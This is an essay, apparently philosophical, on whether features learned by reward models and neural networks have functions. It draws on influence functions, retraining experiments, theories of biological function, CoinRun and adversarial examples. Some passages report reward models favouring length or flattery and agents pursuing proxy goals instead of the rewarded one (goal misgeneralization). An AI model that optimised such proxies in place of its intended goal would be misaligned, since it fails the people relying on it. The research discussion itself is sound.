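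Dates like these can rule out some explanations of how a feature arose. If the length feature in a reward model was already present in the language model, and responded to the same texts, then the preference data did not create it, though they may have determined how much it affects the score. But we can't tell from a date which property of the data was responsible. Bayazit and colleagues tested verb agreement, but the models were trained to predict all kinds of text. The preposition feature may have become important for agreement because training strengthened it for some other purpose.

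The measure gives only shares, so a feature with three tiny effects can have the same shares as one with three large effects. The researchers therefore selected features with large effects before comparing them. They estimated the effects from gradients instead of ablating every feature, and they warn that this doesn't strictly guarantee a causal relationship. They also found early checkpoints harder to interpret.

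A crosscoder also assumes that a feature responds to the same texts throughout training, because it computes a single activation for each feature from all the checkpoints together. A feature that gradually came to respond to different texts would probably show up as two features, one fading and one growing. This is a serious limitation for anyone tracing a feature's function, because that change may be exactly what they want to find.

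### Tracing a feature to particular examples

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something the model does. The usual tool is the influence function. Let Q be any quantity that depends on the model's parameters, such as its loss on a set of test pairs. If we gave training example z slightly more weight and let the model settle again, Q would change at the rate

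I(z) = −∇Q · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z).

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, ∇Q is the gradient of Q, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The formula multiplies by H⁻¹ because a push moves the parameters further in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

Min and colleagues applied this to a reward model built on Llama-3-8B, using 15,000 pairs of answers from a helpfulness data set. They reversed 6.56% of the labels so that the longer answer was marked as preferred. For Q they used the model's loss on 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was helpful and short. The reversed pairs should have high influence scores, since giving them more weight would raise this loss. A randomly chosen reversed pair scored higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for other scoring methods. When they reversed labels to reward flattery or agreement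 with the user instead, the figure was 71%.

They then looked for errors in the original data that nobody had planted. Human annotators judged 47 of the 100 highest-scoring pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. The annotators judged 38 of the high-scoring pairs to be labelled correctly, so a high score is a reason to inspect a pair but does not show that a rater was biased towards length.

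The result also depends on the choice of Q. When Min and colleagues took their test pairs from a different data set, the 80% fell to 62%. An influence score measures which examples moved the model towards or away from a standard the researcher picked. If the standard is a preference for short answers, the method will find pairs that affected that preference, even if length is not the best description of what the model learned from them.

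Loss on test pairs is also a property of the whole model. To trace a single component, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) replaces Q with a measure of what that component does, and calculates influence only through the component's own parameters. The paper studies induction heads, which are parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and "A" occurs again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "B" next.

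The training samples that most influenced the induction heads were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, database rows and meaningless repeated strings. The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence. The same samples tended to influence different induction heads, and they overlapped much less with the samples that influenced other kinds of heads.

For a reward model, we could let Q be the amount that the feature in the opening case adds to the score. We could then check whether, in the most influential pairs, the preferred answer was longer without being more thorough. Chen and colleagues report only preliminary experiments on features from sparse autoencoders, so we don't yet know how well this would work.

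Influence functions are approximate in several ways. The formula assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss, but even the accuracy-and-length example has no such point, because the loss keeps falling as the accuracy weight grows. For large models, researchers must also approximate H⁻¹. Min and colleagues could not compare their estimates with exact ones at this scale, so they judged the method by whether it found biased labels. Chen and colleagues restrict the calculation to one component, so they leave out examples that affected it indirectly, by changing the earlier parts of the network that supply its input.

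### Training again on different data

The most direct check is to change the data and repeat the training. Chen and colleagues did this with four Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters, while induction heads were forming. In some runs they blocked learning from the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, and in others they repeated those samples. Blocking delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating made them form sooner. Doing either to the same number of random samples had little effect.

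To isolate the property that seemed to matter, they had a language model describe the patterns in the influential samples and write programs to generate artificial examples of those patterns. Adding these examples raised the measure of induction behaviour by 10% to 16% in the four models. This is better evidence about repetition than the list of influential samples alone, because XML files share many other properties.

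In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the influential samples affected how fast the heads formed, but the heads seem to result from repetition throughout the training data. Models trained with these samples added or removed eventually reached scores similar to those of models trained on the unaltered data. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers masked a random 95% of the samples during the critical period. Influential samples from earlier or later in training also worked about as well as those from the critical period. Chen and colleagues describe the influential samples as necessary for the heads to develop, but these results don't support that. To say what training rewarded the heads for, we have to describe a pattern in the whole distribution rather than a small set of examples.

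Removing data can also give a different answer from adding up contributions. The two methods agree in the accuracy-and-length example because the two kinds of pair push the weights in perpendicular directions, so neither affects how the model learns from the other. If we leave out the exceptional 10% and train for the same time, the length weight is 2.57 instead of 1.14. The difference is exactly the 1.43 that those pairs had subtracted. In a real network, examples usually interact. If we remove some, the model makes larger errors on similar ones, which then change the weights more. An example can therefore contribute a lot during training but make little difference when removed.

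Similar methods exist for reward models, although their purpose is usually to repair the model. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) starts with a reward model that has learned to rely on surface cues that predict the preferred answer in its training data. The method estimates how giving each training pair more weight would change the model's loss on different parts of a benchmark. It then calculates the weights for the pairs that should produce the desired change, and retrains the model on the reweighted data. If the retrained model relied less on a cue, this would be evidence that the original balance of the pairs had given the cue some of its influence.

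Reweighting can only use differences already in the data. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) add new pairs instead. They have a language model rewrite an answer to make it better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and label the better version as preferred. They also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question, which makes both answers useless, and label these pairs as ties. Training on the enlarged data improved reward models' average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, by up to 5.4%.

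Suppose we add ties to the two-feature example, meaning pairs in which both answers are equally accurate but one is a unit longer, and train the model to give each answer a probability of ½. Each tie pushes the length weight w by an amount proportional to ½ − σ(w), which is negative as long as w is above zero. When the accuracy weight is 4, this push is almost five times as strong as the one from an original pair whose accurate answer is shorter. The pushes from the original pairs shrink toward zero as the accuracy weight grows, but the push from a tie doesn't depend on the accuracy weight, so the length weight eventually falls to zero however rare the ties are.

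Retraining takes a lot of compute, and Chen and colleagues did not attempt it for the models of 1 and 7 billion parameters that they also examined, where they only inspected which samples ranked highest. Retraining also produces a new network, in which the original feature may have moved, split or failed to form, so the researcher has to decide which new feature, if any, corresponds to the old one. An effect on the final score is easier to compare between the two networks, but any feature that contributes to the score could have caused it.

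## Deciding whether gradient descent confers functions as natural selection does

In the accuracy-and-length example, we could trace the length feature's weight to the training pairs in which the longer answer was also the accurate one. But this history gives the feature a function only if training can give things functions. Philosophers developed the idea of a selected-effect function with natural selection in mind, for traits such as hearts and wings, and gradient descent differs from natural selection in several ways. Whether those differences matter depends on which theory of function we hold.

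### The training-history account

On the training-history account, if training kept an internal state because it helped reduce error, the state's function is to do whatever helped. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein defend a version of this account in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They describe training as a form of artificial selection, in which arrangements of weights that reduce prediction error are more likely to persist. An arrangement's function then depends on how it helped reduce that error.

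*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues against the account on which gradient descent confers functions as natural selection does, but it also describes the account's biological model. Suppose a pattern of activity in the brains of ancestral frogs helped frogs to proliferate by carrying information about flies. The same pattern in today's frogs then has the function of carrying that information, and so it represents flies. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière appeal to historical functions of this kind in AI systems.

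The account implies that the length feature in our example has a function, even though the raters looked only at accuracy. A small step of gradient descent reduces the loss by roughly the step size times the sum of the squared slopes. At the start of training, the slopes are 0.5 for the accuracy weight and 0.4 for the length weight. Their squares are 0.25 and 0.16, which sum to 0.41, so strengthening the length feature produced about 39% of the first reduction in loss.

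### What three theories of function require

Ruth Millikan's theory is the strictest. Roloff explains in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that an item has what Millikan calls a direct proper function only if it belongs to a lineage of copies and selection favoured earlier members because of some effect they had. Millikan also allows an item to derive a function from the mechanism that produced it, if that mechanism already has one.

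Justin Garson's generalised theory doesn't require copying. A trait can also get a function because it helped its bearer last longer than others in the same population. Garson wants the theory to cover connections between brain cells, some of which survive while others disappear, and behaviour that an animal learns through reward. Without the condition about populations, the theory would wrongly give a function to the thickness of icicles, because thick ones outlast thin ones in a thaw. One way to exclude icicles is to say that they don't form a population in the relevant sense, because the survival of one makes no difference to the survival of another.

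Nicholas Shea's theory does not require a state to have been copied or to have had rivals. The state can get its function from a past process that stabilised what it does, and learning from feedback can be such a process.

### Comparing the two processes

Mutations arise whether or not they would help, whereas gradient descent computes which way to move each weight to reduce the loss. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* calls this the crucial difference between training and natural selection, but argues that it is irrelevant to function because both processes optimise something, and so both provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. This can't be the whole answer, because a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl also minimises its potential energy without having a goal.

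*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) gives a better reason to set randomness aside. It analyses a training procedure that never computes a gradient. The procedure adds a small random number, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to each weight in a network and measures the resulting change in the loss, ΔU. It keeps the mutation with probability min(1, e^(−βΔU)) and otherwise restores the old weights. A larger β makes it reject harmful mutations more strictly. The paper proves that, for small mutations, the weights move on average as they would under gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

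We can see why from a single weight. Suppose the loss rises with slope g as the weight increases. Half of all mutations go downhill, and the procedure keeps every one of them. It keeps an uphill mutation of size ε with a probability of about 1 − βgε. If it kept them all, movements in the two directions would cancel on average, so the average movement comes entirely from the rejections:

average step = −βg × σ²/2.

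If g = 2, β = 1 and σ = 0.01, a typical mutation moves the weight by 0.01, but the average movement is only 0.0001 downhill, so any single step is almost entirely random. On a constant slope, the downhill drift and the typical random displacement are both about 1 after 10,000 steps. After a million steps, the drift is about 100 and the random displacement only about 10. Whitelam and colleagues also found the correspondence in simulations with mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks.

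None of the three theories requires random variation, so this difference isn't a problem for any of them. Someone who grants functions to the mutated network but not to the gradient-trained one could justify the distinction by how the weights were produced, but not by their final values. The mutation procedure tries variants and rejects some of them, which gradient descent doesn't do.

The lack of a population is a more serious problem. Natural selection needs rivals, but gradient descent changes one set of parameters. The result about mutations doesn't solve this problem, since Whitelam and colleagues also use a single network and point out that their procedure needs no population. Garson's theory therefore doesn't obviously apply to training, unless the rivals are inside the network.

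Features do compete in one sense. If length were the only feature in the example, training would settle on a length weight of ln 9, or about 2.2. With the accuracy feature present, the length weight approaches ln 3, half as much, because the accuracy feature removes most of the error that would otherwise have increased the length weight. Yet both features are retained, so this isn't differential retention. Many developers add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. A feature then keeps its influence only if training on the data continues to restore its weight, and a feature that no longer helps will fade. This comes much closer to what Garson requires, although it would be odd if a feature had a function only when the developers used weight decay.

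Millikan's theory is hard to apply to gradient descent because it requires copying. When gradient descent changes a weight from 0.69 to 0.70, the result is the same weight with a new value. Even if we called the new value a modified copy of the old one, every version would have exactly one descendant, so no version could reproduce more than another.

Millikan could instead say that features derive their functions from whatever produced them. Roloff illustrates this with a chameleon's skin, assuming that its function is to match whatever the animal is sitting on. On a particular leaf, the skin acquires the function of turning the leaf's shade of green, even if no ancestor's skin ever did. The products of a mechanism can have new functions too. The mechanism that produces bee dances has the function of sending bees to wherever the nectar is, so a particular dance may have the function of sending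 them a mile south-east, even though no bee has performed it before. Garson considers this a cumbersome way to explain new functions. Roloff replies that such functions follow automatically once we accept that some traits have the function of producing a relation, such as a match in colour.

Training software might be a mechanism of this kind. Developers copy the code for gradient descent from project to project because it has produced accurate models, so the code itself has been copied and selected. Its function would be to produce a network that fits whatever data the developers supply. A reward model would then have the derived function of scoring answers as its raters did.

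In Millikan's theory, a product derives no function from a mechanism that has none. Oddly, then, the first network trained with a new algorithm would lack functions that an identical network would have once other developers had adopted the algorithm, unless the inventors' intentions supply them. The derived function also belongs more clearly to the whole network than to its features. The parts of a bee's dance correspond to direction and distance in a fixed way, so the function of the mechanism that produces the dance determines what each part is for. Training software only has to produce some set of features that fits the data, so its function leaves open what any one feature is for.

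The use of derivatives creates a different problem. A heart's function depends on what earlier hearts did, but gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change would affect the loss, without first running the changed network. In the example, when both weights are zero, the first step strengthens the length feature even though it has had no effect on any score, so its past contribution can't be the reason.

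Later steps don't strengthen a feature for its past contributions either. The more a feature has already reduced the error on a pair, the smaller the next push from that pair, whereas in natural selection a type keeps spreading as long as it does better than its rivals. Each small increase in the length weight did reduce the error, but the reduction came after the increase, so a defender of the training-history account can't use it to explain why the increase happened. This damages both Millikan's theory and Garson's, because they explain why an item is present by what it or its ancestors had already done.

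Shea's theory fares better. Late in training, if something raised the length weight above its settled value, the pairs whose accurate answer is shorter would lower it again, and if something lowered it, the other pairs would raise it. The training data therefore stabilise the feature's influence on the score. Stability can't be sufficient for a function, since a ball at the bottom of a bowl is also stable. But each change to the length weight depends on the scores the model gave and on which answer the raters marked, so the process counts as learning from feedback.

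The last difference, if anything, favours the training-history account. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, so a gene with no useful effect can spread because it lies close to a useful one on a chromosome, which biologists call hitchhiking. Gradient descent computes a separate derivative for each parameter while holding the others fixed, so a property that both answers always share gains no weight, however useful other features are. The length feature isn't a hitchhiker, because raising its weight would itself reduce the error.

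Gradient descent assigns credit to parameters, but researchers assign functions to features. Biologists must similarly connect genes to organs, and Neander's definition does so by referring to the genes behind a trait. The connection is harder to make in a network because one parameter in an early layer can affect many features, and the feature that researchers label may not be a unit that training strengthened as a whole.

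### Reinforcement learning

Of the three theories, only Shea's fits ordinary gradient descent without strain. Reinforcement learning comes closer to satisfying the others. In this kind of training, a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each one, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that earned high rewards. Many methods are based on the policy gradient,

E[R ∇log π],

where π is the probability that the model gave to the output it produced, and R is the reward. ∇log π is the direction in which to move the weights to make that output more likely.

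Suppose the chatbot in the opening case gives either a padded answer or a complete one, each with probability ½. This time the reward model partly distinguishes them, giving the padded answer a reward of 2 and the complete one a reward of 3. The probability of the padded answer is σ(z), so raising z makes padding more likely. Producing the padded answer raises z by 2 × ½ = 1 times the step size, and producing the complete answer lowers z by 3 × ½ = 1.5 times the step size. The average change is −0.25 times the step size, so padding becomes rarer, but only because the complete answer lowers z by more than the padded answer raises it.

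Developers usually reduce this noise by subtracting the average reward, here 2.5. z then falls by 0.25 whichever answer the model gives. Some methods generate a group of answers to the same question and compare each answer's reward with the group's average, so the answers compete directly.

The chatbot's outputs vary by chance, it actually produces each one that counts, and the result affects what it does next. In these respects it is like a pigeon that pecks a button more often because pecking has brought it food. Roloff lists behaviour learned this way among the cases Garson's theory is meant to cover, so Garson has good reason to say that the chatbot's way of answering has a function.

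It is less clear that the features behind the answer have a selected function. Training may strengthen a feature after it has helped produce a highly rewarded answer, which brings the feature's contribution closer to a selected effect. But the update uses ∇log π, the derivative of the answer's log-probability, so it can also strengthen a feature that had no influence on the answer, if giving that feature more influence would have made the answer more likely.

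The reward model in the opening case learned from preference pairs, where the raters' choice already determines which answer should score higher. Its training didn't involve testing different scores to see which ones succeeded. On Garson's theory, the case for having a function may therefore be stronger for a length feature in the chatbot trained with the reward model than for the length feature in the reward model itself.

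### Choosing among checkpoints

Developers often test several checkpoints, or several models trained with different settings, and release the one that performs best. These models actually compete for release, and developers judge each one as a whole by running it. Developers and customers then copy the released weights many times, while the rejected versions remain in storage. A feature in one of the copies may therefore exist partly because the same feature helped the original get chosen. This appears to satisfy Garson's condition and perhaps even Millikan's.

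But the choice explains little of what is in the network. Choosing one of 16 checkpoints supplies at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and by then gradient descent may have set billions of parameters. The choice also can't favour a feature that all the candidates share to the same degree. If 16 reward models all rely equally on length and a company picks the one best at detecting factual errors, the choice doesn't explain why the released model has a length feature.

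When candidate models differ in a feature, the developers' test may favour something that the training data didn't. Suppose raters preferred long answers, but the company tests its candidates on proofs and summaries and favours short ones. Gradient descent strengthens a feature that makes answers longer, and the company then picks the model in which that feature is weakest. The feature's history therefore includes two processes that worked in opposite directions.

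Choosing once among checkpoints sorts models that already exist. Some training schemes repeat the choice: they train many networks in parallel and regularly replace the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. These schemes combine variation, copying and repeated competition, so they count as selection even by Millikan's standard, though gradient descent still forms most of the networks' features between rounds.

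### What a shared equation can establish

The mathematical likeness between learning and natural selection goes beyond the result about mutations. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives a common form for both from the Price equation, which biologists use to divide the change in an average trait into parts. Suppose a population contains several types, where type i has frequency qᵢ and trait value θᵢ. If q′ᵢ is the frequency afterwards, the change in the average is

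Δθ̄ = Σ Δqᵢ θᵢ + Σ q′ᵢ Δθᵢ.

The first sum is the change due to some types becoming more common than others, and the second is the change due to the types themselves changing.

Suppose two reward models have length weights of 1 and 3, so the average is 2. Replacing them with three copies of the first and one of the second lowers the average to 1.5, and the whole change is in the first sum. Keeping one of each and training them until their weights are 0.5 and 2.5 also lowers the average to 1.5, but the whole change is in the second sum.

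Ordinary gradient descent works on a single network, whose frequency is 1 both before and after each step. The first sum, which in biology measures selection between types, is therefore zero, and the second sum contains all the change that gradient descent makes.

Frank connects the two cases by taking a limit. He rewrites the first sum as f × Var(θ), where f is the slope of a type's relative success against its trait value. In the copying example, the slope is −0.5 and the variance is 1, which gives the change of −0.5. With weights of 1.9 and 2.1 and the same slope, the variance would be 0.01 and the change only −0.005. As the types become more alike, this change approaches zero. To get a rule for a single network, Frank keeps the slope, which becomes a gradient, and replaces the variance with another quantity that sets the scale of the step, which in plain gradient descent is the learning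 rate.

Frank presents this law as a way of dividing change into parts, not as an empirical hypothesis. He adds that once we know the slopes, the scale and the remaining terms, the frequencies add no information about where the average will move. We can therefore predict the weights without the frequencies, but they are harder to ignore when we ask about functions, because on Millikan's and Garson's theories, functions depend on which types had rivals and which of them lasted or left copies.

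Fitting the equation isn't enough to give a trait a function. As thin icicles melt away, the average thickness of the remaining ones can rise, and the first sum includes this change just as it would for a population of moths, but the icicles' thickness has no function.

The equation is more informative about reinforcement learning, where we can treat the possible outputs as types and their probabilities as frequencies. In Frank's notation, the frequency of a type changes by q(w − 1), where w is its success relative to the average. With two types, this equals q(1 − q)(w₁ − w₂). In the chatbot example, the average change in z has the same form: π(1 − π)(R₁ − R₂) = ¼ × (2 − 3). The match isn't exact, because this is the change in z, and the probability changes by less. But here the formula describes outputs that the chatbot produced and that earned different rewards, so the causes are similar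 as well as the equations.

When a network has several layers, ordinary training can also make a feature's influence grow in proportion to its current size, as a reproducing population does. That growth pattern is not enough to show that features reproduce, since money in a savings account grows the same way. Suppose a feature's influence on the score is s = a × w, where a is a weight leading into the feature and w is the weight leading out of it. Each weight receives a push in proportion to the other, so if they start out equal, s grows at a rate proportional to itself. If accuracy and length receive pushes in the ratio 0.5 to 0.4 and both start out very weak, length grows only about 250-fold in the time accuracy grows a thousandfold.

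### Selecting models or shaping computations

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, disagree about whether to think of training as selection. Some say that training selects, from many possible networks, one that does well on the training data, so we should ask what kinds of network would do well. They often compare training to human evolution, in which selection for reproductive success produced people who use contraception. They worry that a network could likewise do well in training for reasons that would make it behave badly elsewhere.

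Others object that gradient descent never compares whole networks. It changes computations that are already running on particular inputs, so we should ask which computations were active at each update and how the update altered them. On this view, reward causes changes in the network, but that doesn't mean the network will aim at reward.

The example in which the accurate answer is one unit longer in every pair supports the second description. The loss depends only on the sum of the two weights, so a network with an accuracy weight of 4 and a length weight of 0 does as well as one with weights of 0 and 4, or of 2 and 2. So we can't infer which of these networks we have from the fact that training selected one that does well. Gradient descent reaches (2, 2) if both weights start at 0, and (3, 1) if the accuracy weight starts at 2 and the length weight at 0.

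When the accurate answer is shorter in 10% of pairs, the selection description works better. The length weight then approaches ln 3 wherever it starts, so with enough training we can predict the result from the data without following each update. The description is more useful when the data and the length of training are enough to override the network's starting point.

We can describe training as selection without assuming that variation is random. Whitelam and colleagues analyse a procedure that is selection in the everyday sense, because it tries mutations and rejects some of them. When the mutations are small, it still follows the same average path as gradient descent and depends on the starting point in the same way. The bigger difference between the two descriptions is whether training moves in small steps from the current network or can select freely among very different ones.

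Even if we think of training as selecting whole models, we can't infer that every feature in the finished model is there because it helps the model do well. Organisms also have features that were not selected for any benefit, such as hitchhiking genes and the thumping sound of the heart. To show that training gave a particular feature a function, we need to know which updates strengthened it and what it was responding to in the examples that produced those updates.

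## Choosing between properties that occurred together in training

Even if training confers functions, the function of the feature in the opening case may be indeterminate, like that of the magnets in Dretske's bacteria, because length and thoroughness occurred together in training. The best-known example of this problem involves a frog.

### The frog and the fly

A frog snaps its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Where frogs evolved, such things were often flies, so the habit kept frogs fed. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what the brain state that triggers the snap is for. Suppose that flies and small dark moving things always occurred together. Then snapping at flies was exactly as useful as snapping at small dark moving things, and selection could not favour one over the other. A frog will also snap at a lead pellet rolled past it. This is a mistake if the state's function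 is to detect flies, but correct if its function is to detect small dark moving things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor concluded that we can describe the function either way, so a theory that derives content from function leaves the content up to us.

The standard reply is that selection depends on causes. The heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping sound because only the pumping was beneficial. Two properties can therefore have always occurred together in the past without making a function indeterminate, as long as only one of them was beneficial.

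This reply doesn't settle the frog's case, because both properties helped the frog. It snapped because the fly was small, dark and moving, and it benefited because the fly was nutritious. The encyclopedia describes a similar chain in which a gene alters an antelope's haemoglobin, which lets the antelope take up more oxygen, climb to higher ground, find richer pasture and stay healthier. Every step helped the gene spread, so the function of the altered haemoglobin could be any or all of these effects.

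Fodor also raised the problem of properties that necessarily occur together, such as having three sides and having three angles. Similarly, the number of words in any text, during training or afterwards, equals the number of gaps between words plus one, so choosing between these two properties never affects whether a response is an error. The difficult pairs are properties that occurred together in training but can occur separately afterwards.

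### What the user of the signal needed

Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses the signal, which in the frog is the system that catches prey. In the past, this system fed the frog only when there was food where the frog snapped. Millikan concludes that the signal means "frog food", and that snapping at a pellet is a mistake.

In a reward model, the user of a feature is the final layer, which turns features into a score. It succeeded in training when it gave the preferred answer the higher score. If raters chose answers for their thoroughness, that success depended on the feature being stronger in the more thorough answer, and length helped only because thorough answers were also longer. The feature's function is then to indicate thoroughness, and its rise on the padded answer is a mistake. If hurried raters chose by length, the same rise is correct. Millikan's reply can therefore separate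 the two properties even if they always occurred together in training, but only by appealing to the raters' reasons, which the preference labels don't record.

The reply also lets in too many conditions. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga uses the example of a dragonfly to separate two sources of indeterminacy. The dragonfly's target-detecting neurons fire only when something of the right size moves in the right direction. The first source of indeterminacy is the causal chain leading to the signal, since the neurons might represent the mosquito or the pattern of light it casts on the eye. Millikan can exclude the light, because the dragonfly can't eat it. The second is that a single mosquito has many properties that helped the dragonfly benefit from catching it, such as being small, nutritious and not poisonous.

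Millikan tries to shorten the list by counting only what belongs in the least detailed explanation of the user's success, which removes background conditions such as gravity. Artiga replies that being nutritious and being free of poison are real causes of the success, so even the least detailed explanation might have to mention them. Accepting the whole list would make the content determinate, but no scientist attributes that content to a dragonfly.

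Reward models have the same surplus of candidate properties. The final layer's success also required the thorough answer to be on topic, in a language the raters could read and, most directly, the one they preferred. If we count that last condition, every useful feature in the model has the function of indicating the preferred answer, and "thoroughness" no longer distinguishes this feature from the others. Researchers can exclude some candidates by showing raters a short, thorough answer beside a long, padded one. If raters choose the short one, length is a poor explanation of their earlier choices. But "thorough", "complete" and "anticipates the next question" would all remain possible explanations.

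### What the signal responds to

Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the signal, and argues that a visual state represents whatever the visual system was selected to respond to. A frog's eyes and brain react to size, darkness and movement, but they can't react to nutritional value, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog ever had. The state therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and the snap at the pellet is correct. Frogs can still make mistakes on this account. For example, a frog with a damaged thalamus may try to catch an experimenter's hand.

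Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, for which Millikan's and Neander's accounts diverge widely. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them see red, which they enjoy. These kimu climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise, and so avoid predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps kimu away from snorf. On Millikan's account, the new brain state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, while on Neander's it means red. Pietroski points out that these kimu would also eagerly approach a red flag planted in a crowd of snorf.

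To apply Neander's account to a reward model, researchers would vary length and thoroughness separately and measure the feature's activation. Ideally, they would use a copy saved during training, because the account concerns what the network was sensitive to while training was strengthening the feature. If each added sentence raises the activation regardless of its content, the feature responds to length.

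The feature still might not be a length detector, because Neander adds a condition to explain why we see flies and not patterns of light. The frog's visual system responds to light as a means of responding to the fly, so its state represents the fly's visible properties. Similarly, a writer who explains every step uses more words, so thoroughness can cause length. The feature then responds to thoroughness by means of length, and Neander's condition would favour thoroughness. But if the better writers in the training data merely happened to be wordy, thoroughness did not cause the length, and the feature is for length. Two features that compute the same thing could therefore differ in function because of how people came to write the training answers.

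### The coin at the end of the level

Experiments on game-playing networks reproduce Fodor's set-up, using two properties that occur together in training but not afterwards. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin.

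In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents (networks that choose actions) on 100,000 such levels, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but acts as if it were pursuing something other than what training rewarded.

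Counting the coins collected obscures much of this, because the coin is often in the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, found that the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

"Move right" and "go to the end wall" also occurred together in training, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time. The network has a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and helps to adjust the agent's actions during training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference to it across 950 images. The action output had therefore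 learned to favor moving right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, even though they share most of the network and learned from the same levels. Langosco and colleagues attribute this to different learning biases.

On Millikan's account, the agent makes a mistake when it runs past the coin, because every success in training required a coin where the agent was heading. On Neander's account, an internal signal that sends the agent right has the function of responding to coins only if it was sensitive to them. If it wasn't, the agent is like a kimu heading for the flag. The experiment can't show which account is right, because both are consistent with everything the agent did.

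### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers raise the same problem with patterns that mean nothing to people. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network give the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that many such alterations exploit patterns that do predict the label. The paper calls these patterns "features", although they are properties of images, not signals in a network.

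Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let f(x) measure how strongly a pattern is present in image x, with an average of zero over all images. The pattern is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

which means that it tends to be stronger in pictures of cats. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the most damaging small change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

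A useful pattern that fails the second test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful pattern, robust or not.

To show that such patterns exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues took an image, say of a dog, altered it imperceptibly until a standard classifier labelled it "cat", and added it to a new training set with that label. They chose the new labels at random for one set, and for another they gave every image of a class the same wrong label. They then trained new classifiers on these sets and tested them on unaltered images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy.

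| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, everything a person could see in the training images indicated the wrong class, so the new classifiers must have learned from the alterations. What they learned helped them recognise real cats. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon", because ears or a tail are no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

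Suppose a feature in the classifier responds to one of these faint patterns, and someone adds the pattern to a picture of a dog. On Millikan's account, the feature's function is probably to indicate cats, because the labels depended on which animal was in the picture. Its response to the dog picture would then be an error. On Neander's account, the feature was selected for responding to the pattern, so its response may be correct. The classifier's answer, "cat", can be wrong on either account, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the feature behind it failed.

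The origin of the pattern also matters. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. Cats cause whisker patterns in photographs, so under Neander's extra condition such a feature might represent something about cats after all. The condition would not give this result for a feature that responds to an accidental regularity in how someone collected the photographs.

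In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) point out that a system misclassifies an altered stop sign only if it was a stop sign detector to begin with. Otherwise, it was detecting some complicated structural property all along, and the alteration reveals this. They use this point against the proposal to stop talking about content and treat the system's output as reliable evidence of stop signs. If the structural property and stop signs only happened to coincide in the training photographs, we have no reason to rely on the system in new cases. Ilyas and colleagues' results weaken this argument somewhat, since the faint patterns also predicted the labels of photographs outside the training set. But those photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so the results don't show that the patterns would predict labels elsewhere.

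Some adversarial examples don't use predictive patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. The network's response to them never helped in training, so training history gives no reason to call it a correct detection. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether even the predictive patterns are as useful as ordinary ones. It argues that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

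### When the properties sometimes came apart

If two properties did not always occur together in training, feedback on the exceptions can show which one the feedback depended on. In the accuracy-and-length example, the 10% of pairs that were exceptions showed that raters preferred accuracy, although length kept some weight. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere.

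Training examples in which the two properties don't occur together aren't always so effective. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

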